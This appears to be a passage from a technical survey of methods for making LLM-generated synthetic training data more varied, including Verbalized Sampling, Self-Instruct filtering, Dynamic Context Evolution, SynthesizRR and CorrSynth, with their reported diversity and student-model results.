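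The sharpening argument could explain some of this. Base models learn from much of the same text, so their probabilities are likely to be similar. Suppose a second model gives the five openings above probabilities of 0.35, 0.30, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08. Before sharpening, two reviews, one from each model, would have the same opening 26% of the time. If training raises both models' probabilities to the power 3, that becomes 49%, even if neither model was trained on the other's output. But Jiang and colleagues did not compare models before and after preference training. They say the causes are unclear and mention shared data and training on other models' output as possible causes.

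The strength of the effect depends on what counts as similar. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two answers to the same request share a topic and format, which raises their similarity score regardless of content. Among pairs of answers that gave clearly different ideas in response to the same prompt, they found that 20 to 32% scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so some effect remains, but a score above 0.8 does not by itself show that two answers are near-duplicates.

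They also re-examined the best-known example, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two groups of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Of 750 new answers from 15 more recent models, 80.5% used a river. The weaver came fourth, at 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket. Dozens of rarer images also appeared, such as a train, a glacier and a candle, many of them in answers that listed several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used a river. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

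So the evidence for the two groups is weak, but the concentration on one image is well supported. Nobody has measured how often people would choose a river. It is an old and obvious comparison, and without a human score we can't tell how much of that 80% is due to the models. The Texygen table had the same problem.

Adding a second generator from a different developer will probably help less than expected. If both models favour the same sentences, their combined dataset will repeat them too.

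### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Researchers are working on training methods that preserve diversity. *PRISM* (2026), for example, trains models to produce different kinds of correct answer on demand. But most people who generate data can't retrain the generator. Zhang and colleagues change the prompt instead. Their method, Verbalized Sampling, asks the model for five answers, each with a probability, and tells it to sample at random from the full range of possible answers. A variant asks only for answers with a probability below 0.10, which pushes the model towards less common ones.

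The reasoning behind it starts from an extreme case, a model that always gives the same response to a given prompt. Such a model always tells the same joke when asked for one, but when asked for five it gives a list of five different jokes, even though the list is always the same. Asking for probabilities as well could make the answers reflect how common each one was in the base model's training text. There is some support for this last step, because when Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities, the numbers, averaged over ten tries, were close to how often the states appear in a large collection of web text.

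In the Tulu 3 experiment, Verbalized Sampling kept diversity at around 30% through every stage of training, while diversity with direct requests had fallen to 10.8% after DPO. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of directly requested jokes 1.83 and pairs from Verbalized Sampling 3.01. But a plain list of jokes, with no probabilities, scored 2.93. For poems and stories, the plain list scored much closer to the direct request, and the probabilities made more of a difference.

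Zhang and colleagues then tested the method for generating training data. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition-style maths questions under each type of request, and Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions. The researchers trained three small Qwen models on each set and tested them on three collections of maths problems. The table gives the average accuracy over both generators and all three trained models.

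| How the questions were requested | Student accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No synthetic data | 32.8% |
| One per request | 30.6% |
| One per request, after step-by-step thinking | 33.7% |
| One per turn in a conversation | 33.2% |
| Five as a plain list | 34.3% |
| Five with probabilities | 36.1% |
| Five with probabilities, after step-by-step thinking | 36.9% |
| Five with probabilities per turn in a conversation | 37.5% |

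Training on questions requested one at a time made the students slightly worse on average than no training, and the largest drop was from 40.7% to 34.5%. Training on questions requested five at a time with probabilities gave scores 5.5 points higher than training on questions requested singly. Asking for a plain list accounted for 3.7 of those points, and adding probabilities accounted for the other 1.8. The probabilities improved on the plain list for every combination of generator and student, though sometimes by only 0.3 points. Diversity is a likely reason for the gains, but the requests could also have changed how hard or how well-posed the questions were.

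A smaller experiment is closer to label-conditioned generation. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for plausible but wrong solutions to school maths problems, which are useful as negative examples in training. When they asked directly, only 34% of the solutions were wrong, and most of those contained the same mistake. When they asked for probabilities and step-by-step thinking, 89% were wrong and the mistakes varied more. This request improved label correctness as well as diversity, unlike looser sampling in ZeroGen. Adding the better negative examples to the training data raised a student model's accuracy from 34.1% to 36.8%.

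Some models wrote worse when the method required them to produce several answers at once. GPT-4.1's poems fell from 68.6 to 63.7 on a quality score given by another model, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 60.6 to 69.7. Requesting too many answers also lowers quality, so Zhang and colleagues mostly requested five.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit from asking for probabilities. It compared Verbalized Sampling with asking for all possible answers in one list, on simple questions with many valid answers. After 100 answers, GPT-4o had covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain list and 87.2% when asked for probabilities too. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from requesting several answers together, which lets the model avoid repeating what it has just written. This fits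 El-Hajjami and Salinesi's finding that their generated software requirements became more varied when they asked for 20 per request.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem on their own. However, they tested this by switching off a model's reasoning, which is quite different from asking for a list, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably raises measured diversity. But a list only protects against repetition within one request. In the extreme case above, 200 requests for five jokes would still give the same five jokes 200 times.

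## Why repetition grows over a long generation run

A generator without preference training would still repeat itself in a long run. Each request starts from a blank context, so nothing steers the model away from what it wrote before. The common ideas appear early, and after that most requests produce something the dataset already contains.

### How many different ideas to expect

Suppose each text expresses one idea, and idea $i$ has the same probability $p_i$ on every request. The chance that one text doesn't use it is $1-p_i$, and the chance that none of $n$ independent texts uses it is $(1-p_i)^n$. Subtracting that from 1 and adding up over all ideas gives the expected number of different ideas:

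$$E[D_n]=\sum_i\big(1-(1-p_i)^n\big)$$

Ecologists use the same formula to work out how many species a sample should contain. It also gives the number of new ideas to expect from $m$ further texts, in a form adapted from *On species richness and rarefaction*:

$$E[D_{n+m}]-E[D_n]=\sum_i(1-p_i)^n\big(1-(1-p_i)^m\big)$$

The factor $(1-p_i)^n$ shrinks as $n$ grows, so the same number of extra texts adds less and less.

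For example, suppose every positive film review praises one thing, with these invented probabilities: acting 0.40, story 0.25, photography 0.15, music 0.10, dialogue 0.06, costumes 0.03 and editing 0.01.

| Reviews written | Expected different ideas (out of 7) | New ideas per 100 reviews since the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3.11 | 62 |
| 10 | 4.21 | 22 |
| 20 | 5.18 | 10 |
| 40 | 5.93 | 3.8 |
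| 80 | 6.46 | 1.3 |
| 160 | 6.79 | 0.4 |

After 20 reviews, about eight have praised the acting, but there is only an 18% chance that any has praised the editing. If all seven ideas were equally likely, 20 reviews would cover 6.7 of them on average. If preference training squared the original probabilities, 20 reviews would cover 3.7 on average.

Nobody knows how likely a real generator is to produce each idea, but we can use the dataset to estimate the chance that the next text will contain a new one. The estimate is the number of ideas that have occurred exactly once, divided by the number of texts. If 1,000 reviews contain 30 such ideas, the chance is about 3%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) shows that the estimate stays near 1 when paraphrases count as different ideas, but falls towards zero when they count as the same idea.

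### Separate requests to real models

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) sent 1,100 open-ended prompts to 20 models, ten times each, at a temperature of 1. A classifier trained on human judgements classified two answers as different if a user would benefit from seeing both. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 different answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. Small models did better, and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters averaged 6.74.

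LLM outputs seem to be especially repetitive when the model is asked for one text at a time. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o invent products for college students and measured the ideas' diversity as 1 minus their average cosine similarity. A hundred ideas generated one per session scored 0.452, while a hundred drawn at random from 20 lists of 100 ideas each scored 0.679. Students' ideas scored 0.773.

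Repetition slows a run's progress but doesn't necessarily stop it. As the pool of GPT-4o ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from a human idea to the nearest generated one fell from 0.546 to 0.478, with no sign of levelling off. For the human idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell less, from 0.762 to 0.711.

### Self-Instruct's overlap filter

One remedy is to compare each new text with the earlier ones and discard it if it is too similar. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) did this when using GPT-3 to write instructions for training a model to follow instructions. The pool began with 175 tasks written by people. Each prompt showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model. A new instruction joined the pool only if its ROUGE-L score with every existing one was below 0.7. The process produced 52,445 instructions.

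ROUGE-L compares two texts by their longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the subsequence has $\ell$ words and the texts have $a$ and $b$ words, the score is usually $2\ell/(a+b)$.

| New instruction | Common words in order | ROUGE-L | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write a review praising the music in a film | 8 | 0.89 | Discarded |
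| Compliment the cast of a movie in a short critique | 3 | 0.32 | Kept |

The filter discards the instruction with a new subject and keeps the one that only rewords the old subject. It usefully removes near-copies, but it can't distinguish a new idea from a new wording of an old one.

A filter like this can also improve an overlap score without adding any content. Take the three reviews from the Self-BLEU example, and suppose "this movie was a joy from start to finish" arrives first and "the film was a delight from start to finish" second. Their ROUGE-L is 0.67, so the filter keeps both. It then discards "this movie was a delight from start to finish", which scores 0.89 against the first. Pairwise Self-BLEU drops from 0.56 to 0.36, although the two remaining reviews make the same point. (If the discarded review had arrived first, it would have been the only one kept.)

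The filter also wastes a lot of output. According to *SeDi-Instruct* (2025), a threshold of 0.7 removes about half of the generated instructions, while 0.85 removes roughly 20%. Papers such as *SeRL* (2025) still use the stricter 0.7 threshold.

In Self-Instruct, human ratings of the trained model almost stopped improving after about 16,000 instructions, even though all 52,445 had passed the filter. Rewordings of earlier instructions may be part of the reason, but extra training data usually helps less as the dataset grows anyway.

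### Dynamic Context Evolution

Lingo and Chhajer compare meanings instead of words, and change the prompt as the dataset grows. In their main experiments, they sent OpenAI's gpt-5-mini 200 separate requests for five ideas each, for a total of 1,000 candidates per run. The three tasks were sustainable packaging ideas, exam questions in introductory biology and computer science, and creative writing prompts. They also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, but only on packaging.

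With a fixed prompt and no memory, the average distance from a new idea to its nearest predecessor fell from 1.0 to about 0.20 within 60 requests. Dynamic Context Evolution (DCE) tries to prevent this with a loop:

1. **Write a new prompt.** It lists the ten most recently accepted ideas and five from the most crowded areas as things to avoid, and shows how many ideas each category has. It also includes one of four instructions in rotation: fill a sparse category, reverse an assumption in recent ideas, borrow from an unrelated industry, or obey an extreme constraint such as working without electricity.
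2. **Discard obvious ideas.** The model estimates how likely each of its five ideas was to come up, as in Verbalized Sampling. The program discards any idea with an estimate of 0.10 or more.
3. **Discard duplicates.** The program turns each remaining idea into an embedding and discards it if its cosine similarity with any stored idea is above 0.85.
4. **Store the rest** and start again.

The first 40% of the prompts ask for broad exploration, and the rest focus on gaps. Step 3 can catch rewordings that Self-Instruct's filter would miss. For example, "smart water bottle" and "intelligent hydration vessel" share no words, but their embeddings are nearly identical.

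The main measure is the collapse rate, the share of ideas from the last 50 requests that have a cosine similarity above 0.85 with an idea from the first 50. The table also gives the share of candidates that the duplicate filter discarded, first with a fixed prompt and then with DCE's changing prompts.

| Task and model | Collapse, no memory | Collapse, DCE | Duplicates, same prompt | Duplicates, DCE |
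| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Packaging, gpt-5-mini | 4.0% | 0% | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| Exam questions, gpt-5-mini | 34.0% | 0% | 15.5% | 8.1% |
| Writing prompts, gpt-5-mini | 8.4% | 0% | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| Packaging, Claude Haiku 4.5 | not given | not given | 30.1% | 11.0% |

DCE's zero collapse rates follow from the method. The filter and the collapse rate use the same embeddings and threshold, so an idea that passes the filter can't count as collapsed. When Lingo and Chhajer checked the packaging ideas with a different embedding model, DCE still had no collapse, but the run without memory had only 0.8%, so there was little collapse for DCE to prevent.

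The duplicate columns are better evidence because they count duplicates before the filter removes them. Changing the prompt cut duplicates by almost half for exam questions and by more than 60% for Claude, but made little difference to gpt-5-mini's packaging ideas. Each figure comes from a single run.

Step 2's 0.10 cut-off apparently removed nothing in any of the eight runs behind those columns, since duplicates account for every discarded idea. The prompt tells the model to aim for probabilities below 0.10, and the model may simply have reported numbers in that range. The same cut-off would have removed 85% of the ideas from a run without that instruction.

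Lingo and Chhajer also tested the parts separately on packaging. These cluster counts, from an algorithm that groups similar ideas, come from one run of each version:

| Version | Collapse rate | Clusters after 200 requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 5.6% | 2 |
| Obvious ideas discarded | 3.2% | 14 |
| Duplicates discarded | 0% | 9 |
| Both filters | 0% | 2 |
| Changing prompts | 2.8% | 17 |
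| Changing prompts, duplicates discarded | 0% | 19 |
| Full DCE | 0% | 18 |

All three versions with changing prompts have many clusters, which suggests that the prompts broaden the range of ideas more than the filters do. But a single run is weak evidence, because three runs without memory gave 2, 14 and 17 clusters. DCE was much steadier, at 18, 18 and 17. The comparison also depends on the minimum cluster size. Lowering it from five ideas to three gave the runs without memory an average of 32.7 clusters, against 19.7 for DCE.

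Another measure, Effective Diversity Volume, multiplies each idea's distance from its nearest stored neighbour by 1 minus the model's own probability estimate, then averages the results over a batch. With DCE, the last batch's score was 23.6% of the first's, compared with 20.4% without memory. With three runs each, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50).

The student results are also hard to interpret. Lingo and Chhajer trained a classifier to predict the categories the generator had assigned to its ideas, then tested it on held-out ideas from the same generated dataset. On exam questions, with only the most common categories included, its F1 was 83.8% without memory and 12.7% with DCE. The DCE classifier had only 54 training examples, compared with 355 for the one without memory. Repetition probably also made the no-memory test easier, since some of its test questions may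 have been near-copies of training questions. Relaxing the duplicate threshold to 0.90 gave 164 examples and an F1 of 44.9%. None of the test data was human-written, so these scores don't show which dataset would train a better student.

### Showing the model its earlier texts

Putting every earlier text in the prompt would give the model a complete record, but the total input grows quickly. If a model generates 1,000 reviews of 100 tokens one at a time, it outputs 100,000 tokens but must process about 50 million tokens of earlier reviews. DCE avoids this by listing only 15 ideas, and Greenstein and colleagues include a subsample once their set gets too large. Comparing each candidate with the stored examples also takes longer as the set grows, though with about 2,000 examples it still took them no longer than roughly one request to a model.

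Over short runs, keeping all earlier answers in the conversation works well. When Zhang, Diddee and colleagues did this and asked for a different answer each time, three leading models roughly matched the diversity of eight human writers over eight answers. Rewording the prompt or telling the model to be original helped only slightly.

The benefit fades in longer runs. Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, had a version of GPT-4 write about 1,200 product ideas in one session with all the earlier ones in context, and the new ideas still became more and more similar to the old. They compare this to catching fish and throwing them back: the more you have caught, the more often you catch the same one again. If $N$ ideas include $u$ different ones, they estimate the size of the pool, $T$, from

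$$u=T\,\big(1-e^{-N/T}\big)$$

With 13.8% repeats, this gives a pool of about 3,700 ideas. A prompt that made the model list short titles first and then make them bolder produced 11.7% repeats, which gives a pool of about 4,700.

The equation is close to the formula at the start of this section when all ideas are equally likely, but real ideas are far from equally likely. In another set of about 1,200 GPT-4 ideas, a collapsible laundry hamper came up 30 times. With 3,700 equally likely ideas, each would come up about 0.3 times on average. The true pool is therefore probably larger than 3,700, but many of its ideas are so rare that a normal run would never reach them.

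Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) found in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* that new ideas ran out much sooner. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 research ideas on each of seven topics, listing the titles of all earlier ideas in the prompt and asking it not to repeat them. Only about 200 ideas per topic were not duplicates, and almost no new ones appeared by the end. Both groups counted a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a duplicate, but they used different embedding models, which may explain part of the gap between their results.

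A model's output can also become more like earlier texts when the prompt presents them as good examples. Meincke and colleagues found that a list headed "Here are some great ideas" raised the average similarity among GPT-4's new ideas from 0.377 to 0.403. In experiments by Terwiesch and colleagues, examples lowered diversity only from 0.585 to 0.572. These scores compare the new ideas with each other, so they don't show whether the model copied phrases from the examples.

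Some influence from earlier texts may be useful. In *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance* (2024), forbidding certain words produced the most varied wording, but using earlier texts as hints produced the best student models. Combining them had little or no advantage over using either alone.

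## How retrieved documents and linked sampling lowered Self-BLEU

Dynamic Context Evolution varies its prompts, but the ideas still come from the generator. Two systems from 2024 add variety in other ways. SynthesizRR puts a different existing document into every prompt. CorrSynth changes the sampling so that texts generated at the same time differ more from each other. Both papers report Self-BLEU-5 on a scale of 0 to 100 and include scores for the human datasets.

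### A different document for every example

Divekar and Durrett (2024), in *SYNTHESIZRR*, separate two jobs that a label-conditioned prompt leaves to the generator: finding something to write about, and turning it into an example of the class. Their system takes the subject matter from a large collection of documents:

1. **Collect some human-written examples.** The main experiments use 50 per class, or 100 per class if there are only two classes.
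2. **Search for related documents.** A model called Contriever turns each example and each document into an embedding. The program then finds the documents with the highest cosine similarity to each example. The news collection has 30.1 million articles, and the shopping collection has 15 million product descriptions.
3. **Keep documents with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.9.** A document below 0.4 probably has too little to do with the task, while one above 0.9 may be a copy of the human example.
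4. **Rewrite each document.** The generator turns it into an example of the class that the human example belongs to, and the program stores the result with that label.

The rewriting depends on the task. For AG News, a standard set of short news summaries on four topics, the generator summarises the article in one or two sentences. For a task about political bias, it rewrites the article in either a mocking or a neutral tone. For product reviews, it writes a customer's review from the product description. The prompt can also include a few documents, each paired with a human-written example, to show what a rewrite looks like.

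The main comparison is with few-shot prompting, which gives the generator 32 randomly chosen human examples but no document. Both methods used Llama 2 Chat, with 13 billion parameters, as the main generator. For electronics, few-shot prompting produced a review saying that an unnamed external drive was fast but had unclear instructions. Given the description of a laptop microphone, the same model produced a review that mentioned the microphone's right-angled shape, the size of its plug and distortion when the user moved around.

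### Companies and people in product reviews

Divekar and Durrett used a program to find names in 8,000 product reviews from each source. The retrieval column is for the version with three example pairs in the prompt.

| Names in 8,000 reviews | Human | Few-shot | With retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different organisations | 3,943 | 480 | 2,718 |
| Different people | 3,952 | 400 | 1,528 |
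| All mentions of organisations | 7,233 | 775 | 3,991 |

The few-shot reviews contain about an eighth as many different organisations as the human ones, mainly because they rarely name any, with about one mention per ten reviews. They don't repeat the same names more often. Each organisation comes up 1.6 times on average, compared with 1.8 times in the human reviews.

Retrieval fills in much of this missing detail, but the names often differ from those in the human reviews. Only 12% of the names in the human dataset also occur in the reviews written with retrieval, compared with 5% for few-shot prompting.

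The paper summarises the variety of names as entity entropy. If name $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of all mentions of its type, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Four brands with equal shares of the mentions have an entropy of 1.39, using natural logarithms. If one brand has 85% of the mentions and the other three have 5% each, the entropy drops to 0.59. Higher entropy means that a dataset's mentions are spread more evenly or over more names.

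### Self-BLEU across methods

Divekar and Durrett also compared their data with other researchers' released datasets, using 6,000 examples from each and DistilBERT as the student. Their comparison includes MAUVE, a measure of how closely a dataset resembles human text. It clusters embeddings of human and generated texts and compares how the two datasets are spread over the clusters. The score falls if the generated texts fill clusters with little human text or miss clusters that human texts fill.

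The ranges for SynthesizRR cover eight versions, with two generators, two search methods, and prompts with and without example pairs.

| AG News | Self-BLEU-5 | Entity entropy | MAUVE | Student accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human dataset | 17.1 | 6.6 | – | 90.8% |
| SynthesizRR | 23.7–34.2 | 6.5–7.2 | 89.5–96.0 | 84.1–86.0% |
| AttrPrompt | 39.8 | 6.0 | 52.8 | 79.8% |
| ReGen | 56.5 | 8.1 | 68.1 | 82.7% |

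| IMDb | Self-BLEU-5 | Entity entropy | MAUVE | Student accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human dataset | 27.9 | 7.5 | – | 91.3% |
| SunGen | 15.4 | 4.9 | 68.7 | 84.9% |
| SynthesizRR | 38.0–66.3 | 5.1–5.9 | 53.2–78.7 | 74.1–86.3% |
| S3 | 62.2 | 5.7 | 62.0 | 87.1% |

(Both papers describe Self-BLEU as overlap between pairs of texts, which could mean the pairwise variant. But the human IMDb score of 27.9 is close to the 0.30 from ZeroGen, so they probably used the standard version.)

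On AG News, SynthesizRR's texts were less repetitive than those of AttrPrompt, which varies attributes such as subtopic and style, and student models trained on them performed better. They were also much closer to human texts, as measured by MAUVE. AttrPrompt's MAUVE score of 52.8 is probably near the bottom of the scale, since neither paper reports a score below 50. The comparison isn't quite fair, because SynthesizRR used human examples to search for documents, while AttrPrompt needs none. On SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, AttrPrompt's Self-BLEU was 71.5, about twice the human score of 35.5, while SynthesizRR's ranged from 24.6 to 45.3.

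ReGen retrieves documents and uses them without rewriting them. Its texts contain the widest range of names and also have the highest Self-BLEU in the AG News table. People presumably wrote most of these texts, so a high Self-BLEU doesn't necessarily mean that a language model wrote the text. The score may be high because the retrieved texts are longer than the human summaries, or because they include several reports of the same event.

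SunGen shows the opposite pattern. Its reviews, which GPT-2 XL wrote, repeat fewer phrases than human reviews but have the lowest entity entropy in either table.

Retrieval worked less well for IMDb. All eight versions had a higher Self-BLEU than the human reviews, and six were above 50. The retrieved documents were film plots, from a collection of only 42,000. A plot gives the generator names and events, but the generator still has to supply the opinions, which may be where the stock phrases come from. An AG News summary, by contrast, can take almost all of its content from the article.

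By Self-BLEU, S3's examples repeat each other about four times as much as SunGen's, yet the student trained on them scored higher, at 87.1% against 84.9%. S3 trains a student, has a language model look for patterns in the student's errors, and generates more examples to correct them. It also uses a much stronger generator than SunGen does. These advantages could easily outweigh the effect of repeated phrases. The comparison also put SunGen at a disadvantage, because SunGen is meant for large datasets. Gao and colleagues had reached 89.4% with it using 200,000 examples.

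Self-BLEU alone therefore doesn't show which dataset is better for training, even among the eight SynthesizRR datasets. The least repetitive one, with a Self-BLEU of 38.0, produced the most accurate student, at 86.3%. But the student trained on the next least repetitive dataset, with a Self-BLEU of 41.9, reached only 81.6%, while one trained on a dataset with a Self-BLEU of 62.9 reached 84.8%.

### When the document doesn't fit the label

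In a more direct test, Divekar and Durrett replaced the search results with random articles from the same collection and kept the rest of the method the same.

| Task | Documents | Self-BLEU-5 | MAUVE | Student accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AG News | Retrieved | 23 | 92.6 | 85.4% |
| AG News | Random | 22 | 83.4 | 35.6% |
| Political bias | Retrieved | 35 | 66.9 | 78.8% |
| Political bias | Random | 25 | 61.5 | 78.8% |

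On AG News, random articles made the data almost useless without raising Self-BLEU. The student did little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four topics, probably because the prompt often asked for a sports summary of an article about, say, interest rates. If the generator sticks to the article, it writes a business summary with a sports label. In the bias task, the student did just as well with random articles as with retrieved ones. The label there depends on tone, which the generator can change for almost any article.

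Retrieval can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. One printed example from the "camera and photo" class is a review of a car's wiring harness, because the search had found that product. For the 23-class product reviews, a classifier trained on human data agreed with 72.1% of the labels on reviews generated with retrieval and 88.1% on those generated with few-shot prompting. It agreed with only 84.8% of the human labels, so the few-shot reviews, like ZeroGen's greedy ones, were probably just easier to classify.

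Despite the lower agreement, DeBERTa, the larger student in these experiments, did better with retrieval on these reviews, at 72.4% against 68.6%. The average gain over six tasks was small. DeBERTa reached 81.4% with retrieval and 80.1% with few-shot prompting, compared with 89.4% with the full human dataset. Training it directly on the 50 or 100 human-written examples per class, with no synthetic data, gave 80.3%, so synthetic data added little for this student.

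On three tasks with many classes, removing the 17% of SynthesizRR examples on which the student model's confidence changed least during training raised its accuracy by 2.4 points on average. Such examples are often very easy. The same filter lowered accuracy by 27.6 points for the few-shot data, which had fewer difficult examples.

### Sampling two texts against each other

SynthesizRR changes the generator's input, while *CorrSynth* (Kowshik, Divekar and Malik, 2024) changes how the generator picks tokens. The generator writes several texts in parallel, one token at a time. In each text, CorrSynth lowers the probability of tokens that are likely at the same position in the others.

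For two texts, let $a_{<i}$ and $b_{<i}$ be what the generator has written so far under prompts $A$ and $B$. The next token of the first text comes from

$$\tilde P(x_i)\ \propto\ \frac{P(x_i\mid A,\ a_{<i})^{\gamma}}{P(x_i\mid B,\ b_{<i})^{\gamma-\delta}},\qquad 0\le\delta\le\gamma$$

and the second text uses the same formula with the roles swapped. The exponent $\gamma-\delta$ sets the strength of the contrast. If $\delta=\gamma$, the denominator is 1 and the texts no longer affect each other.

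Suppose two positive reviews have both reached "I loved the" after different text. With $\gamma=1$ and $\delta=0.5$, the formula divides each word's probability by the square root of its probability in the parallel review. The numbers are invented.

| Next word | This review | Parallel review | Result, no limit | Result, with limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| acting | 50% | 64% | 20.3% | 30.1% |
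| story | 30% | 25% | 19.5% | 28.9% |
| music | 15% | 9% | 16.2% | 24.1% |
| costumes | 5% | 2% | 11.5% | 17.0% |
| teapot | 0.01% | 0.000001% | 32.5% | 0% |

The contrast makes "costumes" more likely, as intended. But it also makes "teapot" the most likely word, because dividing by a tiny number gives a large one. Kowshik and colleagues prevent this with a plausibility limit. A token stays available only if its original probability is at least $\alpha$ times that of the most probable token:

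$$P(w\mid A,\ a_{<i})\ \ge\ \alpha\,\max_u P(u\mid A,\ a_{<i})$$

They set $\alpha=0.001$. The threshold in the example is then 0.05%, which removes "teapot" and keeps the other four words.

With more than two texts, the denominator multiplies the probabilities from all the parallel texts that count, and their exponents add up to $\gamma-\delta$. Which texts count depends on the version:

- **Within-label** compares texts of the same class. The generator writes two texts per class at once, with $\gamma=1$ and $\delta=0.5$, so two positive reviews move away from each other.
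- **Cross-label** compares texts of different classes, such as a positive and a negative review, to make the classes easier to tell apart. The contrast is much weaker here, with $\delta=0.9$.
- **Hybrid** uses both, with a total exponent of 0.5 for texts of the same class and 0.1 for texts of other classes.

On a set of Indian news headlines, stronger within-label contrast made headlines on the same topic less similar, and stronger cross-label contrast did the same for headlines on different topics.

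It is less obvious why linking two texts makes thousands of them more varied, since each pair is generated independently of the others. The parallel text probably acts as a sample of what the generator usually writes for that class, so the contrast penalises common choices in general. In the extreme case where both texts have the same prompt and no words yet, the formula reduces to $P^{\delta}$, which with $\delta=0.5$ is the same as sampling at a temperature of 2. Some of the extra variety may therefore come from flatter probabilities rather than from the link itself. Sampling texts independently at higher temperatures could separate the two effects.

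The texts also don't stay aligned. The next word may be a verb in one review and a film title in the other, in which case the contrast penalises words that were never likely. Kowshik and colleagues argue that the probabilities still carry some of the parallel text's overall meaning, but they present this as intuition. Averaging over more parallel texts should reduce the noise.

An older technique, classifier-free guidance, continues the same text under a second prompt and penalises what that prompt makes likely. Its effect tends to fade because, after several enthusiastic sentences, even a prompt for a negative review makes further praise likely. CorrSynth avoids this by comparing two texts that each follow their own prompt, and the contrast lasted longer in a small test on film reviews.

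### Less repetition, but not always closer to human text

The main experiments used two open models, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and the larger Mixtral. Every prompt included three randomly chosen human examples. Averaged over four tasks, Self-BLEU-5 was 18.2 for the human datasets, 36.7 for few-shot Phi-3 Mini and 52.1 for few-shot Mixtral. Within-label CorrSynth lowered Phi-3 Mini's score to 17.6. These are the results for each task, with few-shot prompting first and within-label CorrSynth second:

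| Task | Human Self-BLEU-5 | Phi-3 Self-BLEU-5 | MAUVE | Student accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AG News | 17.1 | 33.9 → 13.1 | 91.0 → 82.3 | 83.8% → 84.8% |
| Indian headlines | 7.9 | 15.3 → 9.0 | 86.3 → 83.2 | 69.7% → 71.0% |
| Product questions | 19.8 | 39.9 → 23.5 | 83.7 → 82.3 | 68.5% → 84.7% |
| IMDb | 27.9 | 57.7 → 24.9 | 67.7 → 77.4 | 85.1% → 87.1% |

The student's average accuracy rose by 5.1 points, but about four of those came from the task of recognising humorous product questions. On the other tasks, cutting Self-BLEU by 40 to 60% raised accuracy by only one or two points.

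The IMDb results are another reason not to rank datasets by Self-BLEU. Students trained on data from CorrSynth with Phi-3 Mini, from S3 and from few-shot Mixtral all reached 87.1% accuracy, although the datasets had Self-BLEU scores of 24.9, 62.2 and 66.5, respectively.

MAUVE fell on three of the four tasks with Phi-3 Mini. The clearest case is AG News, where Self-BLEU dropped below the human score and the texts became less like human ones. The hybrid version lowered both scores further, to a Self-BLEU of 12.1 and a MAUVE of 77.5, but its student was slightly better still, at 85.1%. With Mixtral, CorrSynth raised MAUVE on all four tasks, so the method does not always make texts less like human ones.

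The results also depend on the version of the generator. When Kowshik and colleagues repeated the headline experiment with a later release of Phi-3 Mini and the same settings, MAUVE rose from 83.2 to 93.4. Removing the plausibility limit in the repeated experiment lowered Self-BLEU from 12.4 to 10.8, but it also lowered MAUVE from 93.4 to 86.5, and one of the headlines turned into a long row of Xs.

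Closeness to human text isn't a dependable guide to training value either, because it depends on which human texts serve as the reference. In their car-search experiment, Ventirozos and colleagues measured how far the queries from each of nine prompts were from human queries. When the reference was the annotators' queries that made up most of the test set, prompts whose queries were closer almost always trained better students (a rank correlation of −0.92 between distance and student performance). With 15,304 real queries from the website, the correlation was only −0.35, which could be chance. Real shoppers' queries averaged 4.8 words, compared with 17.6 for the synthetic queries.

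### How much came from the examples in the prompt?

Kowshik and colleagues also ran the experiment without human examples in the prompt, which makes it possible to separate the effect of linked sampling from that of changing the prompt. The averages below are for Phi-3 Mini over the same four tasks.

| Prompt | Sampling | Self-BLEU-5 | Student accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No examples | Independent | 66.3 | 66.2% |
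| No examples | Within-label CorrSynth | 37.1 | 67.2% |
| Three random examples | Independent | 36.7 | 76.8% |
| Three random examples | Within-label CorrSynth | 17.6 | 81.9% |

Three random examples reduced Self-BLEU about as much as linked sampling did, but they improved the student by 10.6 points, compared with 1.0 for linked sampling. The examples introduce real subjects and show the generator what people write, while linked sampling can only draw on what the model is already likely to generate. Without examples, Mixtral was even more repetitive, with an average Self-BLEU of 93.9.

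### What each method requires

SynthesizRR needs a collection of documents that suits the task, and for many languages and specialised subjects none may exist. Relevance seems to matter more than size, since even the 42,000 film plots produced usable reviews. When the researchers swapped the main news collection for one from other regions, accuracy fell by 1.2 points on AG News and 6.8 on political bias. Errors in the documents can also end up in the training data.

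Preparing the documents also takes computing time. Embedding took about three hours for each of the news and product collections, with 80 copies of the embedding model running in parallel. Each prompt can then include up to 500 tokens of document text, which makes generation slower and more expensive.

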